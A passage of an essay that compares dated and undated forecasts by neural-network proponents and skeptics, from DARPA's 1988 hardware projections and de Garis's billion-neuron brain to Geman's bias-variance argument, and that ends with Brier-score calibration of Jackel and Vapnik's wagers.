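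Bengio and LeCun wanted algorithms that could handle millions of parameters, use large amounts of unlabelled data and share concepts between tasks. They hoped that a system with broad training "may generalize to a new task from only a few labeled examples". This describes well what language models do, and they wrote it more than a decade before those models became widespread. Unlabelled data also became a main source of learning, though they had not bet that it would.

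But the 2006 hypothesis was about why deep networks were hard to train, and language models are evidence against it. They have many more layers than the networks of 2006, yet they start from random weights, and backpropagation trains all the layers at once to predict words. Their builders do not first train one layer at a time to give backpropagation a better start. Unlabelled text is valuable because it is plentiful and contains so much information, most of which a network trained only on labels would miss.

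The original method did not return in vision either. LeCun told Mitchell that the best image features now come from systems such as DINO, which learn without labels, and that a classifier using those features outperforms any system that learned only from labels. LeCun founded the Facebook laboratory that built DINO, so he is not a neutral judge. DINO learns to predict the features of a complete image from those of a distorted copy, whereas the encoders and decoders of 2006 learned by rebuilding images. LeCun now argues that predicting the input itself works for language and hardly anything else.

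## What proponents said about when

LeCun predicted what would win and why but gave no year, so his forecasts could not be judged late. Apart from the two wagers, with their deadlines of 2000 and 2005, dated forecasts by proponents are hard to find. Most come from people who were planning hardware, selling advice or running a funded project, and hardly any are about recognizing speech or photographs.

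### The hardware DARPA expected by 1994

In October 1987, when enthusiasm for backpropagation was high, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a five-month study of neural networks. Its panels heard about 250 presentations, including one by Jackel on Bell Labs' view of funding for the field. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the panels what neural networks are good for, how anybody knows that, and how well other techniques do the same job.

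In the final report, DARPA (1989) rated hardware by how many connections between units it could store and how many it could process per second. The panels projected that new technology would reach about 10¹⁰ stored connections and 10¹² connections per second within five or six years (by 1993 or early 1994). They expected one special type of chip in about three years and another, made of gallium arsenide instead of silicon, in five. They thought engineers might stack the new chips by the thousand.

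A comparison of digit readers that Jackel, Vapnik and nine colleagues published in 1995 allows a rough check of the projected speed. LeNet-5 needs about 400,000 multiplications and additions per digit and took 0.04 seconds on an ordinary workstation, which is about 10 million connections per second, or 100,000 times slower than projected. The panels had special hardware in mind, and an experimental machine may have come much closer, but ordinary researchers trained their networks on workstations.

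The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had 60 million parameters, less than 1 percent of the 10¹⁰ in DARPA's storage projection for 1994. It had more connections than parameters because it shared weights, but the machine DARPA projected should still have held it easily. So either the projection was far too optimistic, or something besides hardware was missing in 1994.

The study's conclusions about hardware also seem to conflict, though both make sense as parts of an appeal for funding. The panels expected no major hardware bottleneck over the period, provided that somebody funded a balanced development programme. They also warned that hardware was already holding back important applications, and that without better machines the field "will once again drift off into the wilderness".

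In September 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Day of Brain-Like Computers Is Dawning*, DARPA was recommending $400 million over eight years, or $50 million a year. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* described this as potentially one of the agency's largest programmes ever. In November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), DARPA announced $33 million over 17 months, about $23 million a year, and said it would look at the results before deciding whether to spend more. This was less than half the annual funding on which the hardware forecast was conditional, so it would be harsh to mark that forecast simply as wrong.

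In the September article, Tom Schwartz, a neural network consultant, also forecast that sales of software for building networks would grow by 50 percent a year and reach $150 million by 1992. He gave both an amount and a date, which most researchers did not. But his forecast was about sales, which can grow even if customers get nothing useful from the software.

Proponents more often said "soon" than gave a date. In a 1995 issue of Naval Research Reviews that he guest-edited, Joel Davis recalled predicting in 1985 that biologically motivated networks would arrive shortly. He thought that work he had presented six years after the prediction bore him out. He may have been right, but because he had set no date, he could choose when to check.

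### A billion neurons by 2001

Hugo de Garis, who led a group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, set the boldest date. He put the deadline in the title of a chapter, de Garis (1995), *The Evolutionary Engineering of a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001*. His networks grew inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states according to fixed rules and the states of their neighbours. A string of instructions such as "turn left" or "split" made trails of cells spread through the grid, and the trails formed connections where they collided. Instead of backpropagation, he used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the best, to improve the strings.

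His argument was about hardware. In *"CAM-BRAIN" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), de Garis wrote that memory was cheap enough to store the grid and that the bottleneck was the speed of updating it. His machine from MIT updated 200 million cells a second. A Japanese machine due by the end of 1997 might manage 100 billion. A small network filling a cube of a million cells would need about 500 updates, so growing and testing one would take

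500 × 1,000,000 / 100,000,000,000 = 0.005 seconds,

and 100 generations of 100 candidates would take about a minute. On the MIT machine the same job would take about seven hours. De Garis thought this breakthrough was less than a year away, or at most a few years. He did concede that a billion neurons by 2001 would probably require a new machine built from nanoscale electronics. He also expected full molecular-scale engineering "within a decade or so".

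His progress reports show the forecast failing. *de Garis brain project* (Broderick, 1996), a mailing-list message that quotes de Garis's web page, reported that the group already had 10 million neurons and expected to hit the target on time. To reach a billion in five years, the number had to double about every nine months. Thirteen months later, *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains* (Broderick, 1997) reported that the page still listed 10 million neurons and still described the project as on time. By then the number had to double about every seven months.

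De Garis got the speed he wanted a little late. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, described a machine that could evolve a network of about 1,000 neurons in roughly a second. De Garis and colleagues gave its update rate as 150 billion cells a second, more than he had asked for, but it could hold at most 40 million neurons. In February 2001, the year of the deadline, de Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, were aiming for 75 million neurons, or 7.5 percent of a billion, to control a robot kitten.

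De Garis forecast processor speed more accurately than he forecast what his group would build with it. He set a target for the artificial brain's size but not for its abilities, so even reaching a billion neurons would not have established what it could do.

### Conscious machines and human-level machines

In *Cunning humans, selfless machines*, Salt (1995) quoted Igor Aleksander of Imperial College, a leading British neural network researcher, as saying that researchers already "have a theory to describe 'artificially' conscious machines". Aleksander was describing a theory he believed he had, not predicting when such a machine would be built. Salt, a computing lecturer who thought such talk close to mysticism, did not quote any date for building one.

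Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and later co-founded DeepMind, was the only one to say how unsure he was of his date. According to Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), he expected human-level artificial intelligence around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 2018 to 2036. He was forecasting artificial intelligence by any method, so he counts only loosely as a proponent of neural networks.

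Legg based his forecast on computing power and expected computers capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but the first supercomputer to reach that speed in the official rankings did so in 2022, and such machines are still rare. His main forecast is still open because the interval he gave has ten years left. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives even odds that by 2028 an artificial agent will handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects a system covering the whole range of human cognition three to six years after that. If "human-level" meant the whole range, his central date has moved to between about 2031 and 2034, later than his original one but still within the interval.

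### Who gave dates

The table lists the forecasts that came with something to check.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA: hardware processing 10¹² connections a second | 1988 | 1993–94 | about 10⁷ on an ordinary workstation in 1995 |
| De Garis: a machine updating 100 billion cells a second | December 1995 | within a few years | 150 billion by April 2000 |
| De Garis: an artificial brain of a billion neurons | 1995 | 2001 | 75 million planned in February 2001 |
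| De Garis: full molecular-scale engineering | 1995 | about 2005 | did not happen |
| Legg: 10¹⁸ operations a second commonplace | 2009 | 2020 | did not happen |
| Legg: human-level artificial intelligence | 2009 | 2025–2028, with 90% between 2018 and 2036 | open |

Only the forecast about updating cells came close. The others whose dates have passed were too early, those about the billion neurons and the workstation speeds by a wide margin. But six forecasts from three sources are too few to say much about proponents in general, especially since one man made half of them.

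The table's omissions may be more informative than its entries. It has no forecast that neural networks would beat other methods at recognizing speech or objects by a certain year, and nothing from the best-known proponents. Hinton, LeCun, Terrence Sejnowski, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Paul Werbos, who described backpropagation in his 1974 thesis, all had plenty of chances to name a year. If any of them did so before 2010, the statement is not well known. It might still turn up in an interview, where people often say things they would leave out of a paper. *Interview with David E. Rumelhart* (Anderson and Rosenfeld, 1993) is one of a long series of interviews with the field's founders.

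The gap probably exists because funding plans need dates and academic papers don't, and a reviewer might well object to a date in a paper. DARPA had to plan five years ahead, de Garis had an eight-year project to justify, and Schwartz advised an industry that wanted to hear about growth. All three had reasons to prefer early dates, so the surviving forecasts probably make proponents look more impatient than they were. Jackel is the exception among leading proponents, since he accepted two deadlines with only dinners at stake.

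### Bigger computers and more data

Many proponents are now remembered for forecasting, without giving a date, that neural networks would work once computers were fast enough and data sets large enough. The best-known version is Hinton's remark in his 2012 lecture that computers in the 1990s had been thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. He was looking back, so whether the remark counts as a forecast depends on who had said something similar in advance.

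Several people had linked progress in neural networks to faster computers or more data. DARPA's panels wrote in 1988 that hardware was limiting important applications. The Bell Labs comparison of 1995 forecast that the advantage of networks would grow with the size of training sets, and LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that faster computers and more data favoured learning over hand design. In 2003 Simard and colleagues gave faster computers as one reason why a design from Bell Labs suddenly performed twice as well. The idea was common enough that Salt, a critic, wrote in 1995 that researchers had virtually abandoned the networks of the 1950s because computers could not perform enough calculations.

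Hinton's statement goes further than any of these. He claimed that backpropagation, an existing method, would win with enough computing power and data, plus better-chosen starting weights. In the years just before 2009, by contrast, the leading proponents, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton himself, expected deep networks to need unsupervised pre-training. Bengio and LeCun also argued in 2007 for new learning algorithms.

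Hinton once thought backpropagation was "a silly idea". He told Mitchell that he withdrew as an author of the famous 1986 books on neural networks at the last minute because he had decided that the future was Boltzmann machines, which are networks of units that switch on and off at random and learn by a different rule. He now calls the decision a mistake.

*Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, by Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Luca Gambardella and Schmidhuber, gave the strong claim its first clear test in 2010. They trained ordinary fully connected networks on graphics cards with plain backpropagation, using many layers, many units per layer and a great many distorted copies of the training images, but no convolutional filters or pre-training. The error rate on MNIST was 0.35 percent, compared with 1.53 percent for the ordinary two-hidden-layer network in LeCun's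 2006 table and 0.95 percent for Hinton's network with pre-training.

This was good evidence that computing power could replace pre-training, but weaker evidence that computing power was all that mattered. The distorted copies also gave the network more data, and people had to know which distortions leave a digit readable. Simard's much smaller convolutional network had reached 0.4 percent error with similar distortions seven years earlier. The result was also limited to digits, so a reader in 2010 could accept it and still doubt that it would carry over to photographs.

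### From a factor of 1,000 to a date

Hinton's diagnosis implies that computers were about 1,000 times too slow, a gap of about ten doublings in speed. Ten doublings take 15 years at 18 months each, or 20 years at 24 months each. Counting from 1995, computers would have been fast enough between 2010 and 2015, a range that includes the ImageNet result of 2012.

Someone in 1995 could have supplied the doubling time behind that impressive-looking forecast. Simard and colleagues later estimated that speed increased about 30 times from 1995 to 2003, which is one doubling every 20 months. At that rate, the thousandfold gain would arrive in 2011.

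Nobody in 1995 could have supplied the factor of 1,000, though, and the date depends heavily on it.

| Assumed shortfall in 1995 | Doublings | Fast enough by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 2005–2008 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2010–2015 |
| 4,000 | 12 | 2013–2019 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 2020–2028 |

Hinton said "thousands", so the third row fits his words at least as well as the second. A forecaster who could not rule out either 100 or 100,000 could only have said that neural networks would win some time between 2005 and 2028. That forecast would have been honest, but it would not have helped a researcher decide what to work on the next year.

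Knowing exactly which network would win would not have been enough to predict the date. The 2012 network had 1,000 times as many parameters as LeNet-5 and 20 times as many training images as MNIST. If the work of training grows in proportion to both, it needed about 20,000 times as much computation. This estimate is crude because it ignores how often each weight is used and how many times training goes through the images. A 20,000-fold increase is 14.3 doublings, which gives a date between 2016 and 2024 if training takes no longer than it did for LeNet-5. LeNet-5 took 20 days to train and the 2012 network took less than a week, so the forecast should be even later.

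The network arrived early because researchers had switched to graphics chips, which carry out many calculations at once. The switch gave them a jump in computing power beyond the ordinary doublings of processor speed. To predict it, a forecaster in 1995 would have had to foresee that video game sales would pay for hardware that happened to suit neural networks.

Data is even harder to forecast, because the amount of labelled data doesn't double at a regular rate. It grows when somebody decides to collect photographs and get people to label them. The ImageNet contest used 1.2 million images, about 170 times as many as the 7,000 digits LeCun found at Bell Labs in 1988 and about 400 times as many as the 3,000 training photographs in the Caltech-101 tests, so Hinton's "hundreds" is about right. But nobody in 1995 could have predicted Fei-Fei Li's data set from a trend. Without it, or one like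 it, there would have been too little data to train a network on, even with a fast enough computer.

The forecaster would also have had to know that other methods would gain less from the same computers and data. Faster machines helped SVMs too. The Bell Labs comparison gave a reason to expect networks to gain more, but it concerned computing requirements more than accuracy.

### Why critics heard an excuse

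Without numbers, no result could have refuted the condition, because proponents could blame any loss on a slow computer or a small data set. Hinton's numbers made it testable. He would have been wrong if networks a thousand times larger, trained on hundreds of times more images, had still lost to hand-designed features in 2012. But he gave those numbers in 2012, the same year the networks won.

A critic in 1988 could also have cited DARPA's own study. Its panels heard about 77 attempts to apply neural networks, only four of which had led to systems in use. All four ran on personal computers. The most successful, which steadied voice signals on long-distance telephone lines, consisted of a single artificial neuron. DARPA's plot of computing requirements showed that current applications were well within what existing machines could do. The panels blamed the small scale of the work on a lack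 of funding. That may have been fair, but the spare capacity made it hard to persuade people that the field needed much bigger computers.

The results also gave sceptics little reason to be patient. Sejnowski's network told sonar echoes from a rock and a metal cylinder apart 90 percent of the time, which compared well with human operators and conventional programs. Another network classified vowels with the same error rate as the best conventional method. Feynman's third question was what else would do the job, and by that standard the networks did about as well as the alternatives. The critics were being asked to fund research based on an extrapolation that networks would pull ahead on larger problems.

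Some evidence seemed to contradict the view that networks needed to be larger. Simard and colleagues had found that a bigger network did no better on handwritten digits. Proponents could correctly answer that digits were too easy to need a bigger network, but critics had come to expect that kind of answer.

Proponents could have avoided the problem by stating their conditions in advance, even without naming a year. In 1998, for example, one of them could have written that a convolutional network with at least 10 million parameters, trained on at least a million labelled photographs, would make fewer errors than the best system with hand-designed features. That claim would have gone untested for over a decade and then come true, and people would now quote it. Instead, proponents set a new condition once the old one had been met. In 2020 Hinton was again calling for a massive increase in scale,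 on the grounds that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections while GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, had 175 billion parameters. He may be right again, but a critic who considered this kind of argument an excuse in the 1990s would recognize it.

### What the believers did with their time

What researchers choose to work on can show roughly what they expect, even if they never name a year. LeCun stopped working on neural networks in about 1996 and spent some five years compressing scanned documents for the internet, which seems at first to show that he didn't expect networks to prevail by 2000.

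He gave other reasons himself. He told Mitchell that AT&T's break-up had taken away the engineers and the business that turned his research into products, that the community had lost interest, and that he had been depressed about it for a while. He had also just become head of a department that had to find something useful to do at the height of the internet boom. These reasons would have pushed him out of the field whether he expected success in five years or twenty.

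His return to neural networks is better evidence, because he chose it. He left AT&T early in 2002 intending to resume his neural network research and apply it to computer vision, first at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton and 18 months later at New York University. He evidently thought the work was worth doing then, ten years before the ImageNet result. But academics can take on problems they expect to last a whole career, so his choice is consistent with his expecting success at almost any date. He now says that reviving the field took about ten years and succeeded "beyond our wildest dreams", which suggests that he wasn't working to a schedule that events then confirmed.

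Jackel's career provides even less evidence about dates. He later managed research on learning robots at DARPA, the agency he had addressed in 1987, which suggests that he still believed in machine learning. But such a programme can fund any method that works, so his role doesn't show whether he still expected neural networks to win, or when.

The most telling choice was Hinton, Bengio and LeCun's joint decision, from about 2006, to put much of their effort into pre-training. It suggests that they did not think slow computers and small data sets were the only obstacles. If they had, the obvious plan would have been to collect a million labelled photographs and write fast code for graphics chips. Li collected the photographs, and Krizhevsky wrote the code only after her data set existed. The three were confident enough to keep working on neural networks while the field was unpopular, but they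 spent a good part of that time on a problem that faster computers and better units would largely remove.

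## What the skeptics predicted

Proponents rarely gave dates, but they did predict that neural networks would win. Whether that took any foresight depends on what other researchers expected. A few stated in print that networks would fail at hard problems. Many more preferred other methods at the time, often because SVMs were working well for them. Most researchers said nothing about the future of networks either way. The usual account, that the whole field had dismissed networks, confuses these three kinds of evidence. LeCun and Hinton should be compared with the few people who made predictions, because only a stated prediction can turn out to be wrong.

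The statistician Cosma Shalizi recalls feeling "very retro" when he included neural networks in his data mining course in 2008. He dropped them the next year, three years before the ImageNet result. A teacher with one semester picks the methods that students will need soon, so his decision was not a forecast of what networks might do with a thousand times more computing power.

Vapnik's side of the usage bet was an explicit prediction. A handful of other people made clear predictions, the most carefully argued of them in 1992.

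### The shortage of examples

In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992), Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat called current networks "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning", regardless of parallel or serial hardware or other implementation details. They meant that a faster machine could not make up for missing training examples. Jackel, who bet on neural networks three years later, handled the paper for the journal *Neural Computation*.

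Their argument starts from an identity. Let g(x) be the best possible answer for an input x, and let f(x; D) be the answer of a machine that has trained on a data set D. Now average the squared error over all the data sets of the same size that the machine might have trained on:

E[(f(x; D) − g(x))²] = (E[f(x; D)] − g(x))² + E[(f(x; D) − E[f(x; D)])²].

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which is large if the machine is wrong on average. The second is the variance, which is large if the machine's output depends heavily on which examples it was trained on. Suppose the best output is 0.5. A machine that ignores its training data and always outputs 0.7 has a squared bias of 0.04 and no variance. A machine that outputs 0 after half of the possible data sets and 1 after the other half is right on average, but its variance is 0.25, so its error is larger than the first machine's.

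A flexible method such as a large neural network has little bias, so its errors come mainly from variance, which more training examples reduce. Geman and colleagues thought that hard tasks would need far too many examples. They imagined a program that reads any legible handwritten character, in any size and lighting, on any material. Theorems guarantee that a network will reach perfect accuracy on this task if its training set and its number of units grow without limit at suitable rates. But they wrote that a large enough training set "exists only in theory", and that engineers would therefore have to build the important knowledge into the machine.

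Geman and colleagues saw no reason to expect hidden units to do much better than other nonlinear devices, such as Gaussian kernels. Their argument therefore applied just as much against the kernel machines that Vapnik and his colleagues were developing at about the same time. They thought neural networks were well suited to easier jobs, such as deciding on loans, where a bank has 20 or so facts about each applicant and many thousands of past records.

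They also ran an experiment on digits that Guyon and Bell Labs had supplied. A nearest-neighbour program did almost exactly as well as a neural network when it compared images pixel by pixel. They then measured similarity by how much one digit had to be bent to turn it into the other. Shifting a digit sideways added nothing to this measure, and tilting a stroke slightly added little. The nearest-neighbour program improved significantly, and they concluded that a good representation mattered more than a clever learning method.

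### What Geman and colleagues got right

The bias-variance decomposition is an algebraic identity, so later results could not refute it. Geman and colleagues were also partly right that networks need built-in structure, such as the shared filters of a convolutional network. They had already cited LeCun's 1989 digit reader as a case where constraints improved a network, so the later success of convolution counts partly in their favour.

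A decade later, Simard and colleagues, who favored neural networks, reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that standard neural networks did about as well as other methods that treat an image as a plain list of numbers. Such a network did not easily learn how the pixels were laid out, even from a large set of distorted copies. Geman and colleagues had used the knowledge that a slightly bent 2 is still a 2 in their 1992 bending measure of similarity. Simard and colleagues put much the same knowledge into the training data through elastic distortions.

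Geman and colleagues wanted much more structure than convolution provides. They believed that "categorization must be largely built in". The ImageNet winner of 2012 had small shared filters, but it learned entirely from labelled photographs what a dog looks like from behind or in shadow.

Those photographs covered only a tiny fraction of the possible images. Each one contained 150,528 numbers, so even if every number could take only two values, there would be 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible images. Geman and colleagues were right that no training set would cover a space like that, but wrong to think that a flexible machine needed one that did unless engineers had built in the important generalizations. Zhang's 2016 experiments are the clearest counterexample, because networks flexible enough to memorize random labels still did well on new images when the labels were correct. In 2022 Shalizi listed this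 among the important facts about machine learning that nobody yet understood, and he was not sure it was unique to neural networks.

Read literally, the 1992 prediction was true, because it was about "current-generation" networks, which never learned to recognize objects in ordinary photographs. But Geman and colleagues also wrote in their summary that learning to recognize objects in real scenes from examples was possible in theory but "for all practical matters, not feasible". That broader claim was not limited to current networks, and it was wrong by 2012. Before then, it was about as hard to test as the proponents' promise that networks would succeed with enough data, because Geman and colleagues never said how many examples would be too many.

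### The reply to statisticians in 1994

Two of the three authors, Bienenstock and Geman, repeated the prediction in a form that is easier to check. Their 1994 *Comment* responded to a review that introduced neural networks to readers of *Statistical Science*. They argued that recognizing objects in general would require representations that hardly change with an object's pose, shape or lighting, and that learning such representations from examples was "nearly impossible with realistic training sets".

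Skeptics thought handwritten digits gave a misleading impression of progress. Digits are essentially bent lines, there are only ten of them, and very large training sets were available. On such problems, nearest-neighbour methods typically did nearly as well as neural networks, and often did better. The warning proved sound, since success on digits did not carry over directly to photographs, and LeCun's ordinary convolutional network did badly on the Caltech-101 image set.

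The main claim began to look doubtful in 2006, when an SVM using features learned by LeCun's network recognized new toys well. So the network had learned something close to the representation that Bienenstock and Geman thought nearly impossible to learn. Until 2012, they could have objected that toys photographed in a laboratory were very different from the real world.

Bienenstock and Geman also recommended a shift of emphasis from training to architecture, and they were half right about this too. Convolution, rectified units and the skip connections of residual networks were all important changes of architecture. But Bienenstock and Geman used the word to mean modelling, in which a person works out a suitable representation of the problem, whereas the successful architectures made it easier for the network to find its own representation.

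Some skeptics attributed part of the field's popularity to how it was presented, observing that "Boltzmann machine" sounds more exciting than "semiparametric estimation via maximum likelihood". They also thought that people exaggerated the field's successes, since many supposed applications were only demonstrations. The complaint was reasonable, as DARPA's survey of applications had already suggested.

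Breiman, a statistician, made no forecast in the comment printed directly after theirs, but he took a more favorable view. He wrote that the hype about brains had put him off too, but that five years of neural network meetings had changed his mind about the field. He had found practical people who would use any method that worked and who judged it by its error rate.

### A small but honourable niche

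Maurice Wilkes, the engineer who had led the Cambridge team that built one of the first stored-program computers, attended presentations in Nuremberg in January 1990 on using neural networks for speech. He decided that the networks could not match conventional methods and that he could forget about them "for the time being". In *A Personal Revisitation of Neural Nets* (2002), he still thought he had been right. Neural networks did not start to displace conventional methods in speech recognition until 2009, which supports his judgment.

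For the 2002 note, Wilkes asked people he knew for examples of neural networks that had proved really useful. Several mentioned reading ZIP codes, but nobody could give him details, so he looked them up. The US Postal Service's system for handwritten addresses used three different modules to read digits, one of which came from the Bell Labs network. Other software had to find the address on the envelope, read the words and check them against a national directory. He concluded that neural networks had won "a small but honourable niche".

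He suspected the situation was similar in other fields, though he admitted he had followed up only this one. He seems to have missed the check readers in banks, a much larger niche.

He thought it impossible to know how far neural networks would develop, expected progress that was "not likely to be rapid", and saw no sign that they would come to dominate the recognition of characters and scenes. The last remark accurately described the evidence in 2002, and it held up as a forecast for nearly ten years. Progress then became very rapid, and neural networks came to dominate computer vision within a year or two of 2012.

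Wilkes reported the reasoning behind much of the doubt. People said that a neural network was the second-best solution to any problem, because if it worked with little human knowledge, a method with more knowledge would surely work better. He did not fully endorse this, and pointed out that networks run fast and can adapt to new conditions by retraining. The argument depends on people being able to write down the knowledge that matters. They could do this for the layout of an envelope, but for photographs, researchers' best work after years of effort was the hand-designed features that lost in 2012.

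Wilkes also knew that neural networks are "very hungry for computation" and that cheaper computing had helped to revive them around 1980. This was the main part of the proponents' case, but he did not extrapolate from it.

### Yudkowsky and the analogy with the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, did not belong to the neural network research community or to its rivals. He criticized the popular argument that a neural network should become intelligent because it resembles the brain. In *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared this to building a flying machine with flapping wings because birds have them. He wrote that a network trained with backpropagation resembles biology about as much as "a voodoo doll resembles its victim". He also mocked anyone who counts the brain's signals per second, buys a computer that performs as many operations,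 and expects intelligence to appear.

Someone could accept all of this criticism and still expect neural networks to win, because it addresses only one reason for expecting that. The criticism has held up fairly well. Krizhevsky and colleagues used rectified units because they made training faster, and that speed didn't depend on any resemblance to neurons. The comparison with the brain may still have been a useful source of ideas to try, and several of Yudkowsky's readers defended using analogy this way.

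Yudkowsky came closer to a prediction in an essay of 7 December 2008. According to a summary that MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, reposted for LessWrong readers, he held that a common way to fail was to try to create an intelligence without understanding what intelligence is. On this view, real progress requires understanding first. Later progress counts against that premise, because the people who built the networks that transformed vision and language understood a good deal about training but had no agreed theory of intelligence, or even of why their networks did well on new examples.

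It is harder to say how low his expectations were. He told one reader that he was "no fan of neurons". But in another essay, which MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* dates to 17 November 2008, he treated logical systems and neural networks as just two designs out of many and granted that backpropagation worked well on a wide range of problems. He evidently did not expect neural networks to lead to general intelligence, but he named no task at which they would fail, so results on ImageNet could not prove him wrong.

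Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research and a long-standing critic of neural networks, was more definite about reasoning. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, he called purely numerical networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well", though he also found fault with purely symbolic systems. The contest over photographs did not test his claim about reasoning. Large language models have since provided strong evidence against it, because they are numerical networks that can solve difficult reasoning problems.

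### What reviewers seemed to think

Whatever people predicted, general opinion of neural networks was certainly poor. The best-known sign is that papers with "neural networks" in the title were more likely to be rejected by the Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) conference. The conference's organizers remarked on this in 2000, according to Simard and colleagues. Papers had better chances if their titles mentioned support vector machines (SVMs), Bayesian networks or variational methods (a family of techniques for approximate probability calculations).

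Simard and colleagues give no figures, and a correlation like this need not mean that reviewers disliked the method. For example, reviewers might accept 40 percent of papers by experienced authors and 10 percent of papers by newcomers, whatever the subject. If experienced authors wrote half of the SVM papers but only a fifth of the neural network papers, reviewers would accept 25 percent of the SVM papers and 16 percent of the neural network papers without any prejudice. But if the best researchers had moved to other methods, that was itself a judgement on neural networks. Either way, reviewers who rejected papers in 2000 were judging those papers, not forecasting what would happen by 2012.

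### LeCun's complaint and the case for SVMs

In a 2017 prize lecture at NIPS, the machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi compared current practice in the field to alchemy because so much of it lacked theory. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years despite "ample empirical evidence that they worked very well in many situations". He compared those researchers to someone who looks for his car keys under the street light even though he lost them somewhere else.

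He argues from history that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before the theory of flight. But these inventions all worked, and many more unexplained devices never did. Yudkowsky used the airplane to argue nearly the opposite, since the Wright brothers had calculated that theirs would fly before it did. Both can be right, because a builder may be able to calculate lift long before anyone has a full theory of it.

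People who chose SVMs had a good answer to LeCun that did not depend on theory, which was that SVMs were as accurate as neural networks on many tasks and easier to use. The best SVM matched Simard's convolutional network on digits when both were trained with simple distortions. Wilkes called neural network design "an art rather than a science", in which every specialist had favourite training methods. According to Simard and colleagues, researchers thought that good results required "arcane black magic". An SVM has a single best solution, so two laboratories with the same data, kernel and settings will get the same classifier, whereas neural networks that start from different random weights generally end up different. Geman and colleagues had also found that further training could make a network worse.

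This answer was strongest in the late 1990s. By 2003 Simard and colleagues had shown that a simple network could work without most of the tricks, some of which they thought had been needed only because computers were slow. By 2006 there was also good evidence that convolutional networks were much better than SVMs on cluttered images. So LeCun's complaint is fair for the mid-2000s, particularly for images. It is less fair to someone with a few thousand records and no spatial layout to exploit, who lost nothing by using an SVM. Neither position is a forecast, because a researcher could prefer SVMs for next year's paper and have no opinion about which method would work better with a million photographs.

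### Vapnik in 2015

Most of what is known about Vapnik's views after he lost the usage bet comes from Lipton, a deep learning researcher who heard him speak at a conference in Berlin in 2015. According to Lipton, Vapnik acknowledged that deep learning performed impressively on practical problems. He no longer suggested that people would stop using it.

He now objected to the kind of achievement deep learning was. He said that ideas come from either God or the devil, and that the difference is that God is clever. In his career the devil had always appeared as brute force, and he thought deep learning and big data both had an element of it. He also said that deep learning was not science, because it distracted from understanding how learning works. He compared reaching that understanding to building a Stradivarius, and solving practical problems to playing the violin, since a violinist can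 have a wonderful feeling for the instrument without knowing why it sounds as it does.

One of Vapnik's remarks has some empirical content, although none of them is a prediction and no error rate could refute them. He and Nathan Intrator of Tel Aviv University pointed out that a baby does not need billions of labelled examples to learn. Geman and colleagues had made a similar point in their 1992 paper, which Intrator read in manuscript. They noted that children learn a new word after hearing it once or twice, and took this as a sign that machines would need built-in knowledge, because nobody could collect enough examples. By 2015 people had collected enough, and Vapnik objected that the machines needed so many.

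## Whether the believers were better calibrated

Neural networks beat other methods on photographs, but whether their proponents were the better forecasters also depends on how sure they were. A forecaster is well calibrated if events he gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts with probabilities attached. LeCun correctly predicted that learned features would beat hand-designed ones, but one success is almost no evidence about his calibration, because overconfident people are often right too.

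A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities of rain on the days when it does rain.

A researcher may spend 30 years on neural networks because he is sure they will succeed, or because he gives them one chance in ten and thinks success would be valuable enough to justify the work, so his persistence alone doesn't show how confident he was.

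The best-known measurements of expert calibration come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts to forecast political and economic events in a project that ran for almost 20 years. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or strengthening it. Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, published by Knowledge at Wharton, that events to which experts gave a 90 percent probability happened about 70 percent of the time.

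Reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. According to *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper on the project, Tetlock did not find that they were as bad as chimps throwing darts. He found that they struggled to beat experts from other fields or simple extrapolation from past frequencies, and that they became less accurate the further ahead they looked.

### Scoring the two wagers

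The Brier score is a common way to combine calibration and accuracy in one number. Code each outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and let p be the probability the forecaster gave it. Over n forecasts, the score is

[(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n.

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. On Tetlock's figures, an expert who says 90 percent and is right 70 percent of the time scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than always saying 50 percent. If he had said 70 percent, he would have scored 0.21.

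Jackel and Vapnik each won one bet and lost the other. If a man was equally confident in both of his bets, with probability c of winning each, his score is

[(1 − c)² + c²] / 2,

which is never lower than 0.25. Neither man wrote down a probability, so the table shows what their scores would have been at various levels of confidence.

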